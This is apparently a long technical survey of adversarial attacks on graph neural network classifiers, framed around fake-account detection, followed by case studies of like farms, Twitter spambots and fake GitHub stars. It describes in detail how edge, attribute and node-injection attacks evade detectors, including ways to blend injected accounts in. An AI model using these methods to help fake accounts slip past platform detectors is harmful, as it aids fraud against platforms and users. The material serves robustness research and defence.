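Nettack is built to attack a single target node. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) adapted it to attack a whole network by picking a new random target for each change, but the program did not finish on Cora-ML within three days. Their method, Metattack, directly tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. It also drops the assumption that the model's weights stay fixed, since training on a poisoned graph changes them.

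Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training process, like the learning rate, and computes how the final result depends on it. Training takes $T$ small steps, each of which moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the training loss:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A).$$

Every step uses $A$, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on every edge. If $L$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, its full gradient with respect to the edges has two parts:

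$$g=\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial A}.$$

The gradient $g_{uv}$ combines an edge's direct effect on a trained model's answers with its effect on what the model learns. The attacker calculates the second effect by working backwards through all the training steps. Metattack gives each pair of nodes the score $g_{uv}(1-2a_{uv})$, where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if a link exists and 0 otherwise. The factor in brackets reverses the sign for existing links, since those can only be deleted. Metattack changes the pair with the highest score, retrains the model on the new graph, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

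The attacker cannot calculate the loss on the unlabelled nodes without their labels. In the most successful version of the attack, the surrogate first predicts these labels, and the attack then treats the predictions as correct.

Changing 5% of Cora-ML's edges, about 400, raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. When Zügner and Günnemann left out the second part of the gradient, the rate rose only to 17.2%, so almost all of the damage came through training. Another test, in which they changed a quarter of the edges, supports this. The accuracy of a model trained on the original graph fell only from 85% to 83% on the altered one, while a model trained on the altered graph got just 52% right even on the original graph. A sybil operator who adds fake links after the detector is trained would presumably gain little from choosing edges this way.

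Metattack needs the attributes, the links and the training labels, but not the model it attacks. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) still calls this grey-box setting the commonly used one. In a more restricted test, the attacker had only 30% of the nodes, and changing 10% of the edges still raised the GCN's misclassification rate to 21.2%.

The method takes a lot of computation and memory because it computes a gradient for every pair of nodes at every training step and stores all the intermediate weights. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that an ordinary graphics card can handle graphs of up to roughly 20,000 nodes. An approximation that saves memory by not storing the weights reached 20.7% on Cora-ML.

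### Projected gradient descent: fractions of an edge

Both Nettack and Metattack commit to one change at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead consider all changes together. They give each pair of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 flips it completely. A value of 0.3 adds three tenths of a missing link or removes three tenths of an existing one. No real network has such links, but the GCN's formula accepts them, so the attacker can improve all the numbers gradually:

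$$s^{(t)}=\Pi\!\left[s^{(t-1)}-\eta_t\nabla f\big(s^{(t-1)}\big)\right].$$

Here $f$ is low when the model makes many mistakes, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection that enforces the budget. If the numbers add up to more than $\Delta$, the projection subtracts the same amount from each and sets any negative results to zero. It also caps each number at 1. Suppose the budget is 2 and a step produces 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 2.8. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 2.

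After 200 such steps, the attacker has to convert the numbers into whole edge flips. Xu and colleagues treat each number as the probability of flipping that pair, draw 20 random graphs, and keep the most damaging one within the budget. Because no flip is final until then, a better choice can still replace an early one.

With 5% of the edges changed on Cora, projected gradient descent raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy search that used the same kind of gradient. Metattack reached 22.7%, but it was at a disadvantage because the model stayed fixed. When the model could retrain, Metattack reached 29.6% and a version of projected gradient descent designed for retraining reached 30.8%. Xu and colleagues call this second comparison not quite fair, since the retrained weights may have been poor.

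The main version of the attack requires the model's weights, so it is a white-box attack. It also stores a number for every pair of nodes.

### PR-BCD: random blocks for large graphs

The number of pairs of nodes grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports that an attack that stores every pair needs around 20 gigabytes of memory for a network of 19,717 papers. For a network of 169,000 papers, the adjacency matrix alone takes up 115 gigabytes if it includes all the zeros.

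Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) starts with a random block of node pairs and applies the gradient step and projection from the previous method to those pairs only. Pairs that the projection has set to zero look useless, so the attacker replaces them with new random pairs. If too few are zero, the attacker replaces the half with the lowest values. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops drawing new pairs, adjusts the values of the remaining ones, and samples whole edges as before. Memory use depends on the size of the block rather than the size of the graph.

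Most pairs of nodes never enter a block. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used blocks of one million pairs on the network of 169,000 papers, which has about 14 billion pairs. The attack can still work without finding the single best set of edges, because a large graph probably contains many sets that are nearly as damaging. On Cora-ML, where both methods fit into memory, changing 10% of the edges reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2% with projected gradient descent and to 64.5% with PR-BCD.

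Geisler and colleagues also changed what the attack tries to maximise. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Pushing this probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the cross-entropy by 2.3 without causing a single new mistake. If there are two classes, moving it from 0.52 to 0.48 creates a mistake but adds only 0.08. An attack that follows cross-entropy can thus spend much of its budget on nodes that the model already gets wrong. The replacement is

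$$\tanh\!\left(\max_{c\neq c^*}z_c-z_{c^*}\right),$$

where $z_c$ is the node's score for class $c$ and $c^*$ is the correct class. This function is steep near zero and flat elsewhere, so the attack concentrates on nodes that are close to changing class. In their experiments, a better choice of objective could double the strength of an attack.

On a network of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly what a model that ignores the links achieves. PR-BCD could attack a single target in a graph of 111 million papers using 11 gigabytes of memory, though only against a model designed for graphs of that size. The attacker needs the model's weights, the graph and the labels. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends the method to poisoning, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts it to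 financial networks, where two accounts can have many separate payments between them.

Like the other searches, PR-BCD is not guaranteed to find the most damaging attack. A model's accuracy after PR-BCD is only an upper limit on its accuracy after the most damaging attack, so surviving PR-BCD does not prove that a model is safe.

### When the attacker cannot see the model

An attacker outside a platform can't see the detector's weights and may not have its training labels, but can learn from the detector's predictions. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) does this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its program, RL-S2V, changes a graph one edge at a time. After the last allowed change, it receives +1 if the detector gives the wrong class and −1 otherwise. Over many attempts, it learns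 to estimate the final reward that each possible change will lead to.

RL-S2V chooses the two ends of an edge separately, which cuts the number of options per edge on Cora from 7.3 million to about 5,400. A GNN estimates the value of each option, so what the program learns on some targets can carry over to others.

For node classification, Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete only one edge, which had to be within two steps of the target. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora.

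| Attack | What the attacker gets from the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.0% |
| Random deletion | Nothing | 78.5% |
| Gradient | Everything | 71.3% |
| Genetic algorithm (mutates and recombines the best attempts) | Class probabilities | 71.2% |
| RL-S2V | Predicted class only | 71.2% |
| Every possible deletion | Predicted class | 70.7% |

RL-S2V did as well as the attacks that had more information and nearly as well as exhaustive search. But that search was feasible only because the attacker had so few options, so the result is weak evidence about larger budgets. When RL-S2V attacked new targets without any queries, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, about half the drop that exhaustive search achieved. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes a later program, ReWatt, that outperformed RL-S2V. ReWatt's designers attribute this partly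 to a better balance between adding and removing edges.

Queries may be difficult in practice, because a platform does not usually publish how it has classified an account, and an operator may find out only when the account disappears. Some attacks therefore use no answers from the model. For node classification, *PEANUT* (2026) needs neither gradients nor weights. It searches for the changes to the graph that most shift the model's internal representations of the nodes. But it does not control the direction of the shift, so even a large one can leave every predicted class the same.

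*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker's view of the graph as well. It studies networks with several kinds of node, such as films, actors and directors. The attacker knows the direct links and correct labels of a set of target nodes, and the attributes of the targets, their neighbours and some candidate nodes for new links. The attacker trains a small surrogate model on this information, then chooses changes using the same kind of projected gradient steps as Xu and colleagues. Each change replaces one of a target's links with another of the same type, so the target's number of links stays the same.

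With up to three such swaps per target, the models misclassified between 54% and 84% of the targets they had previously classified correctly, depending on the model and dataset. For one of the models, HGT, the attack's success rate was 24 to 53 percentage points higher than that of random swaps.

These results are strong for an attack without queries, but the attacker trained the surrogate on the correct label of every target, and the targets were a tenth of all the nodes to be classified. A sybil operator knows which accounts are their own but would also need examples of genuine users. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less applicable when the attacker can observe only a few targets.

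### Why the search favours links between dissimilar nodes

*What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) reports that gradient-based attacks tend to add links between classes, and the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) says that attacks concentrate on links between dissimilar nodes. This is because the model averages over each node's neighbours. On a graph with strong homophily, adding a neighbour from a node's own class reinforces the model's prediction, while adding one from a different class pulls the average away from it.

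Adding links also gives the attacker far more options than deleting them. A paper in Cora-ML with three links offers three possible deletions and 2,806 possible additions. As the example of account t showed, a deletion has little effect while the remaining neighbours all indicate the same class.

The figures usually quoted for this preference are less convincing than the explanation. Zügner and Günnemann found that 71.4% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were new links between different classes, and another 9.4% were new links within a class, so about 88% of the added links joined different classes. But *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) points out that if links ignore class, the expected share within a class is one divided by the number of classes. With seven classes of equal size, 86% of random links would join different classes. Unequal classes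 make this figure somewhat lower. The deletions are no more distinctive, since about 80% of them removed a link within a class, and 81% of the links in the closely related Cora network join nodes of the same class.

Joining different classes is also not enough to make a link damaging. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with DICE, a simple method that deletes random links within classes and adds random links between them. Unlike Metattack, DICE had the correct label of every node, yet it raised the misclassification rate only from 16.6% to 18.0%. Nettack also did far better than random links to other classes (0.01 against 0.61), which shows that the choice among such links matters a great deal. Zügner and Günnemann looked for traits shared by the most harmful links, but they found only a slight tendency to join nodes that were far apart and had few links, and they left the question open.

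Defenders usually have to judge dissimilarity by attributes because most labels are unknown. *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation* (2022) warns that this can mislead, since two nodes may belong together for reasons their attributes don't record. An attacker can also avoid obviously dissimilar links. For example, the Blackknife attack penalises new links whose ends are less alike than those of the links they replace. When Gao and colleagues removed the added links with unusually dissimilar ends, the attack's success rate against HGT fell only from 84% to 83% on a network of papers, but from 63% to 54% on the network of films.

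## What do changed attributes and newly created nodes add?

Most of the attacks described so far change only the links between existing nodes. The operator of a fake account can also rewrite its profile and open more accounts.

### The effect of one changed attribute

In the linear surrogate that Zügner and colleagues attack, the class scores are $\hat A^2XW$. As long as the edges stay the same, each attribute contributes to these scores independently of the others. Take the target's score for the best other class $c$ minus its score for the original class $c_{\text{old}}$. If the attacker adds attribute $i$ to node $u$, this difference changes by

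$$\Upsilon_{ui}=[\hat A^2]_{v_0u}\left([W]_{ic}-[W]_{ic_{\text{old}}}\right).$$

The first factor is the weight with which node $u$'s attributes reach the target $v_0$, which is zero if $u$ is more than two steps away. The second is how much more the attribute counts for the new class than for the old one. Deleting an attribute has the opposite effect from adding it. Nettack therefore calculates $\Upsilon_{ui}$ for every attacker node and attribute and picks the possible change with the largest effect. A word already in a profile, for example, can only be deleted.

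In the earlier example, the fake account t has only two friends, the fakes p and q, which are also friends with each other. Its score was −1, and the surrogate labels it genuine if the score is above zero. All three accounts' profiles enter t's score with a weight of 1/3. If the word "orchid" counts 0.6 more for "genuine" than for "fake", adding it to any of the three profiles raises t's score by 0.2. Adding six words like this, in any order, is enough to get t labeled genuine. But the weights depend on the edges, so once t has linked to the genuine user u, the weight of t's own profile falls to 0.29, and adding the same word there raises the score by only 0.175.

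The second factor is the same for every target that moves between the same two classes, so the same words should recur. On Cora, ten words per class accounted for roughly half of the changes.

Zügner and colleagues found that changing edges moved the surrogate's scores on Cora more than changing attributes did, probably because changing a word alters only one entry in a profile, while a new link brings in a neighbour's whole profile and dilutes the existing ones. Changing both worked best, and took only about three changes to flip a target's predicted class. But this comparison counts every word as a separate change, so attribute changes may be more useful to a real operator than they were in Nettack.

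### Adding new nodes

Graph injection is the formal case closest to opening new accounts. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, write the changed graph as

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A&V_I\\V_I^{\top}&A_I\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\X_I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original $A$ and $X$ do not change. $V_I$ records the links between old and new nodes, $A_I$ records the links among the new nodes, and $X_I$ records the new nodes' attributes. Three budgets limit the number of new nodes, the number of links per new node, and the range of attribute values.

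The new nodes can link to any existing node, which fits following an account better than friending one. An injection attack succeeds when the model misclassifies nodes that were already there, regardless of how it labels the new ones, whereas a sybil operator usually wants the new accounts themselves to pass as genuine.

TDGIA, the attack that Zou and colleagues designed, chooses the links first and the attributes afterwards. It gives each target $v$ a vulnerability score,

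$$\lambda_v=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d_v\,d}}+\frac{0.1}{d_v},$$

where $d_v$ is the target's number of links and $d$ is the limit on links per new node. The first term approximates the weight that a new node would have in a GCN's average for $v$, and the second is its weight in models that take a plain average. With $d=100$, a target with 2 links scores 0.114 and a target with 50 links scores 0.015, so the attack concentrates on poorly connected nodes. TDGIA multiplies this score by $0.33\,p_v+0.67$, where $p_v$ is the surrogate's current probability for the class it originally predicted. This slightly favours targets that the attack has not yet flipped. It adds the new nodes in five batches and recalculates the scores before each one.

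TDGIA chooses the attributes by using gradients to minimise the average of $\max(4+\ln p_v,\,0)^2$ over all targets. A target's term is zero once $p_v$ is below $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, so the attack gains nothing by pushing that target further. The plain logarithm would be a problem here because its gradient grows without limit as $p_v$ approaches zero. The attack also passes each attribute through a sine function scaled to the permitted range, so a value that has reached the limit can still move back.

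Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA on a network of 659,574 papers from KDD-CUP 2020, a competition in attacking and defending such models. The attacker could add 500 papers with up to 100 links each, enough for one link to each of the 50,000 targets. TDGIA reduced the average accuracy of the competition's twelve best defences from 68.6% to 60.5%, with more accurate defences given more weight. The best attack submitted to the competition reduced it to 64.9%. Choosing the links by vulnerability instead of at random or evenly almost doubled the damage.

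The attacker had the whole graph and the training labels. Zou and colleagues call this black-box because the model is hidden, but it is grey-box in the terms used here. The competition's published budget had made the attack recognisable, and most of the defences filtered out nodes with close to 100 links, so Zou and colleagues had to lower their own limit to 88 links per node.

### A single new account

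Giving each new node so many links may not be the attacker's best choice, because a GCN gives less weight to well-connected neighbours. If a target with three links gains a fourth from a new node with no other links, that node enters the target's average with a weight of $1/\sqrt{5\times2}$, or about 0.32, counting self-edges. A new node with 100 links gets $1/\sqrt{5\times101}$, or about 0.04. The target's own attributes have a weight of 0.2, so a new account with no other links can count for more than the target's own profile.

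Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, tested this extreme by adding one new node with one link for each target. The link always goes to the target, so their program, TIRBA, only has to choose attributes. It learns by trial and error from the class probabilities of a trained model that it can query but not inspect. Its reward is the increase in the model's loss, measured against the model's original answer. To narrow the search, TIRBA finds the target's second most probable class and averages the attributes of the nodes in that class that the attacker can see. It then favours attributes that are common among those nodes.

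The table gives a GCN's misclassification rate. PGD is an injection attack that optimises the new node's attributes by projected gradient descent.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random new node | 23.7% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| TDGIA | 28.6% | 25.8% | 70.0% |
| PGD | 48.0% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

The results on Cora and Cora-ML are impressive for a single link. The higher figure for PubMed, a network of papers on diabetes, is less impressive than it looks, because a random node already brings the rate to 62.8%. This may be because PubMed's attributes are word weights, usually small decimals, so a new node with values near 1 dominates the average. TIRBA's attributes are numbers between 0 and 1, not whole words, and the program enforces the attribute budget only through a penalty during training. The low figures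 for TDGIA are not surprising, since its main strength is choosing links and it could not choose them here.

Even a new node with a blank profile can do damage. *PEANUT* by default sets all the attributes of its new nodes to zero. If a blank account links to both a gardener and a spammer, it puts them two steps apart, and the attributes of each reach the other in the second round of averaging. For a two-layer linear model with trained weights $\Theta$, the change in the existing nodes' outputs is

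$$S_vS_v^{\top}X\Theta,$$

where $S_v$ holds the weights of the new links. The largest change for a given budget comes from setting these weights in proportion to the leading eigenvector of $HH^{\top}$, with $H=X\Theta$. An attacker who doesn't know $\Theta$ can substitute the model's outputs for $H$, which takes one query and no search. But this solution gives the links different strengths, whereas a follow either exists or doesn't.

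### Why injected nodes stand out

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, compared injection with editing the existing graph. They proved that, against a fixed linear model with no defence, the best injection can do at least as much damage as the best edits on an equal or smaller budget. For every edge an editing attacker would add between nodes $u$ and $v$, the injecting attacker creates a new node linked to both. With suitable attributes, this node has the same effect on $u$ as the edge would, and the attacker can then improve the attributes further. However, the theorem depends on counting a new node as one change, even though the node brings two links and an entire profile.

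Optimising the new node's attributes makes it conspicuous. Chen and colleagues compare two nodes by the cosine similarity of their attributes, which is 1 if the attributes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They showed that in this construction the similarity between the new node and its target never rises, and generally falls, as the attacker optimises the attributes. A defender can exploit this by ignoring every link between nodes that are too dissimilar. In a network where linked nodes normally have a similarity above zero, a threshold of zero could remove all the injected links.

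An example with invented numbers shows how an attacker must trade harm against similarity when creating a new account. Each account has two attributes, the amount of gardening and the amount of advertising in its posts, both measured relative to the average. The detector's suspicion score is advertising minus gardening. A genuine gardener has the attributes (0.8, −0.2) and a score of −1. To make the gardener look fake, the attacker wants to link it to a new account with the attributes (−1, 1), which scores 2. But that account's similarity to the gardener is −0.86, so the defender ignores the link. An account with the attributes (0.5, 1) has a similarity of 0.22 and keeps its link, but it scores only 0.5 and does much less harm.

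The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose for the attacker is to include this trade-off in the objective. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}(G')-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{atk}}}h_u,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the model makes many mistakes, $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of new nodes, and $h_u$ is the similarity between a new node and the weighted sum of its neighbours' attributes. A larger $\lambda$ makes the new nodes blend in better but weakens their effect on an undefended model.

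The table shows how this affected TDGIA on Cora. Each row gives the accuracy of the best model in a group of defences. The last group also used layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, and adversarial training, which trains the model on altered data.

| Group of defences | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore dissimilar links | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% |
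| All standard robust models | 86.0% | 83.4% | 73.4% |
| With extra hardening | 87.3% | 85.7% | 79.5% |

A neural network that ignored all links got 61.8% right, so the defence based on dissimilar links was worse than not using the graph at all when the attacker took similarity into account. The hardened models did much better. The similarity term made little difference to TDGIA on Cora when averaged over all the defences tested (accuracy was 66.9% without it and 65.2% with it), because it helps only against models that check for dissimilarity.

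Filtering links by similarity could also do more harm on a social network, because people often follow accounts unlike their own. A threshold strict enough to remove injected links may also remove many genuine ones.

### From numbers to readable text

All these injection attacks set attributes as numbers, but the owner of a new account has to write a profile. On Cora, a list of zeros and ones corresponds to a set of words, but a readable text that contains those words will contain others too, and some of them may counteract the attack's effect on the score. The problem is worse when the attributes are decimal numbers that summarise a whole text. TDGIA sets each number separately, whereas changing a sentence usually changes many of them together. The most damaging combination may not match any text a person could write, or any text at all.

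*Intruding with Words* (2024) studies node injection at the level of text, which it generates with the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. This is a more realistic test than optimising vectors, since a platform receives words and computes the attributes from them. Zügner and colleagues' limit on unusual word combinations doesn't ensure that attributes correspond to coherent text, because words that often occur together need not form a sentence. Results for freely chosen vectors, including those of TDGIA and TIRBA, probably overstate what someone who has to write the profile could achieve.

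### Attributes from language models

A defender can also use a language model to turn each text into more informative attributes. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 models, combining eight ways of doing this with three kinds of GNN. They poisoned the training data with six attacks on edges and three on text, and compared the results with those for older attributes such as word counts. One of the four datasets, Tape-arxiv23, contains only papers from 2023 or later, which most of the language models are unlikely to have seen in training.

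The table gives a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. TAPE, one of the strongest of the eight methods, has GPT-3.5 suggest a label for each text and explain the label. A smaller language model then turns the text and the explanation into attributes.

| Dataset | Older attributes | TAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% → 74.6% | 81.7% → 78.0% |
| PubMed | 86.2% → 74.1% | 93.1% → 84.9% |
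| Amazon products | 66.0% → 63.8% | 85.9% → 84.3% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.7% → 51.0% | 74.5% → 71.3% |

TAPE lost less accuracy on every dataset, but most of its lead on the last two existed before the attack. On Tape-arxiv23, it was 17 percentage points ahead on the clean graph and 20 on the poisoned one. The better attributes probably help because classification then depends less on the links. On PubMed, 92% of a paper's nearest neighbours shared its topic when similarity was measured with TAPE's attributes, compared with 76% with the older attributes.

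The benefit also varied between language models. When Nettack made five changes per target on Cora, the GCN with older attributes lost 32.0% of its original accuracy. With attributes from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large it lost 31.9%, and with the best of the eight methods it still lost about 21%. All the targets had more than ten links, so the test is weak evidence about new accounts with one or two.

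Ma and colleagues checked whether the advantage came from language models having already seen the test data. They fine-tuned one model, E5-Large, on training sets that included between 0% and 100% test data. More overlap raised accuracy but hardly changed the relative loss under attack, and the advantage remained with no overlap. This suggests that leaks during fine-tuning don't explain the advantage. It doesn't rule out an effect from what a model learned before fine-tuning, although the results on Tape-arxiv23 make that less likely to explain the whole advantage.

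Attacks on text did less damage than attacks on edges. The strongest text attack, MAYA, rewrites sentences while trying to keep their meaning. Models with older attributes lost at most 7.9% of their accuracy under MAYA, compared with 15.5% under Metattack. But Ma and colleagues altered only the texts in the training set, which was a tenth of the nodes, and didn't let the attacker add nodes. Relative losses also give less support to their conclusion that language models make GNNs more robust to text attacks. On PubMed, a GCN with older attributes lost 0.8% of its accuracy under MAYA, and six of the eight language-model versions lost more.

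Combining the two kinds of attack made this weakness clearer. After Metattack, the GCN with E5-Large attributes classified 84.7% of PubMed papers correctly, and adding MAYA reduced this to 77.1%. With older attributes, accuracy fell only from 74.1% to 73.4%. The language-model version was still more accurate, but rewriting the text had cut its lead from 10.6 percentage points to 3.7.

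## How do fake accounts imitate ordinary users in practice?

In the attacks described so far, researchers altered stored datasets themselves, so they knew exactly what had changed. Nobody has such a record for a real platform, so anyone studying fake accounts there must first establish which accounts are fake. Researchers have done this by buying fake activity, comparing suspicious accounts with each other, waiting for operators to make mistakes, or relying on the platform to identify them. Each method finds some kinds of account more easily than others, which limits what researchers can conclude about fake accounts in general.

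### Bought likes

The most direct way to study fake accounts is to pay for likes and see which accounts deliver them. De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues (2014), in *Paying for Likes?*, created 13 honeypots, empty Facebook pages called "Virtual Electricity" whose description asked people not to like them. The researchers advertised five of the pages through Facebook and ordered likes for the other eight from four like farms, businesses that sell likes by the thousand. Two of the eight orders never arrived. A program recorded new likes every two hours.

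| Source | Likes | Delivery | Median friends per liker | Friendships among likers | Accounts closed a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook adverts | 1,769 | Steady | 198 | 6 | 11 |
| BoostLikes | 621 | Steady | 850 | 540 | 1 |
| SocialFormula | 1,722 | Bursts | 155 | 50 | 20 |
| AuthenticLikes | 1,793 | Bursts | 343 | 64 | 44 |
| MammothSocials | 317 | Bursts | 68 | 4 | 9 |

The friend figures cover only likers with public friend lists, and for the last two farms they leave out 213 accounts that had worked for both. (The 2014 text gives a total of 6,292 likes, but its figures for the individual pages add up to 6,222, which is also the total in the follow-up, *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017).)

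Three of the farms delivered their likes in bursts of about two hours. More than 700 accounts liked one page within four hours, and none did later. BoostLikes, the most expensive farm, spread its likes over the whole 15 days, which looked much like an advertising campaign. A detector that looks for sudden jumps would catch the three cheaper farms but miss BoostLikes.

The accounts' other likes show the same contrast. The median number of pages liked was 34 in a random sample of 2,000 Facebook users, 63 for the BoostLikes accounts, and between 1,200 and 1,800 for accounts from the three cheaper farms. De Cristofaro and colleagues think that the farms use each account for many customers and also have it like ordinary pages as cover. But having so many likes is itself unusual, since few real people like a thousand pages.

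BoostLikes' accounts were also closely connected, with 540 friendships among them. Once a platform had labelled a few of them as fake, a GCN could use those links to find others. SocialFormula's accounts mostly had no links to each other or formed isolated pairs and triplets. De Cristofaro and colleagues suggest that this may be deliberate, so that discovering one account doesn't expose the rest.

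The purchase proves that the farm arranged the likes, but not that the accounts are fake. De Cristofaro and colleagues could not tell whether BoostLikes used well-disguised fake accounts or real people. The evidence is weaker still for the likes that came through adverts. The accounts behind them had liked a median of 600 to 1,000 pages, and when the advert targeted the whole world, 96% of the likes came from India. The page had asked people not to like it, so the researchers argue that most were fake. They suggest that fake accounts click on adverts to make their activity look more varied, but they found no direct evidence that these accounts belonged to like farms.

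### Spambots that people took for human

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, studied automated Twitter accounts with convincing profiles. During an election for mayor of Rome, a marketing firm working for one candidate used almost 1,000 of them. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them genuine users. The accounts posted a few times a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, and dozens of real people tried to talk to them. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted it within minutes. Two other groups of spambots, which advertised a mobile app and products on Amazon, also mixed their spam with harmless posts.

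The researchers decided which accounts were bots by comparing each suspect's timeline with all the others and looking for shared behaviour. About half of the accounts that had retweeted the candidate turned out to be bots.

Twitter had let these accounts operate for years. At least 95% of each group was still active when Cresci and colleagues checked, compared with 96.5% of genuine accounts. But Twitter had suspended 73.5% of the 3,351 followers that the researchers had bought from online shops.

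People were no better than Twitter at spotting the new spambots. Cresci and colleagues paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, after checking that they could recognise older, simpler spambots. Three people judged each account, and their majority verdict was correct for 92% of genuine accounts and 91% of the older spambots, but only 24% of the new ones.

The next table shows how many of the new spambots each method found in two test sets, each half spambots and half genuine accounts.

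| Method | What it examines | Election bots found | Amazon bots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers | One account at a time | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot, a public detector | One account at a time | 21% | 95% |
| Classifier trained on older spambots | One account at a time | 17% | 41% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | Accounts as a group | 94% | 94% |
| "Digital DNA" | Accounts as a group | 97% | 86% |

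Digital DNA, which Cresci and colleagues had developed earlier, represents an account's actions as a string of letters. If P is a post and R is a retweet, one account might produce PPRPRRPP and another RPRPRRPR. The longest sequence both contain is PRPRRP. Real people's habits differ, so a large group will share only short sequences. Accounts that share a suspiciously long one are probably bots, even if each looks normal by itself.

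The group methods succeeded partly because of how the researchers built the test. They had labelled accounts as bots because those accounts behaved alike, so a method that looks for similar behaviour was likely to find them. The genuine accounts were a random sample of people who had answered a question on Twitter and had no common cause. The candidate's real supporters would have been harder to tell apart from the bots, since they might also retweet promptly. The clustering method at first put every account into a single group, and it worked only after Cresci and colleagues replaced its clustering algorithm.

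Investigators still find networks by comparing accounts this way. Citizen Lab (2025) describes 37 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that a team led by Darren Linvill of Clemson University had identified. The accounts posted at the same hours, used the same uncommon way of connecting to X, shared identical strings of hashtags, and had stolen profile pictures that did not identify anyone. All were created in 2023, and almost all posted nothing until January 2025. None of these traits would show that a single account is fake, but 37 accounts are unlikely to share all of them by chance.

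### Stars given in lockstep

Users of GitHub, a site where programmers publish software, can star a project, and many people choose software by its star count. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One is an account that stars a single project and does almost nothing else. The other, called lockstep, is a group of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects at about the same time. Their program, StarScout, looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project received stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days.

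Slow delivery alone doesn't defeat a rule like this. BoostLikes took 15 days to deliver its likes, well within the 30-day limit. He and colleagues argue that a seller has to deliver on time, so it must either open throwaway accounts or reuse the same accounts on one project after another.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars, about five sixths of them for lockstep behavior. Some very popular projects had received a few of these stars, and He and colleagues infer that fake accounts gave them as camouflage. To avoid accusing such projects of buying stars, they kept only projects with a clear spike in suspected stars. Each had at least one month with more than 50 suspected stars, making up over half of that month's total. Suspected stars also made up more than 10% of all the stars each project had ever received. This left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.8 million stars.

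He and colleagues chose not to test StarScout by buying stars, because the money would have gone to the sellers. They checked it in two other ways. First, StarScout found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a known campaign that used stars to promote malware. Second, 90% of the projects with suspected campaigns no longer existed on GitHub when they checked, compared with 5% of other projects with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%.

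The project figures are strong evidence that StarScout flags projects that GitHub objects to, but GitHub may have removed many of them for malware or piracy, regardless of their stars. The account figures are harder to interpret, because the 43% that remained could be fake accounts that GitHub missed or real users whom StarScout wrongly flagged. He and colleagues say that their evidence is not enough to justify punishing anyone, and that doing so would usually require private data such as IP addresses.

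Most of the flagged accounts made little effort to look ordinary. In 78% of them, stars made up nearly all the activity. Another 7% mainly gave stars and copied projects, perhaps because some sellers offer both services. The remaining 15% looked more realistic, with their own projects and regular code changes, though some of that code seemed to exist only as cover. These figures probably understate how common camouflage is, because the data leaves out accounts that avoided both patterns.

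### Borrowed accounts

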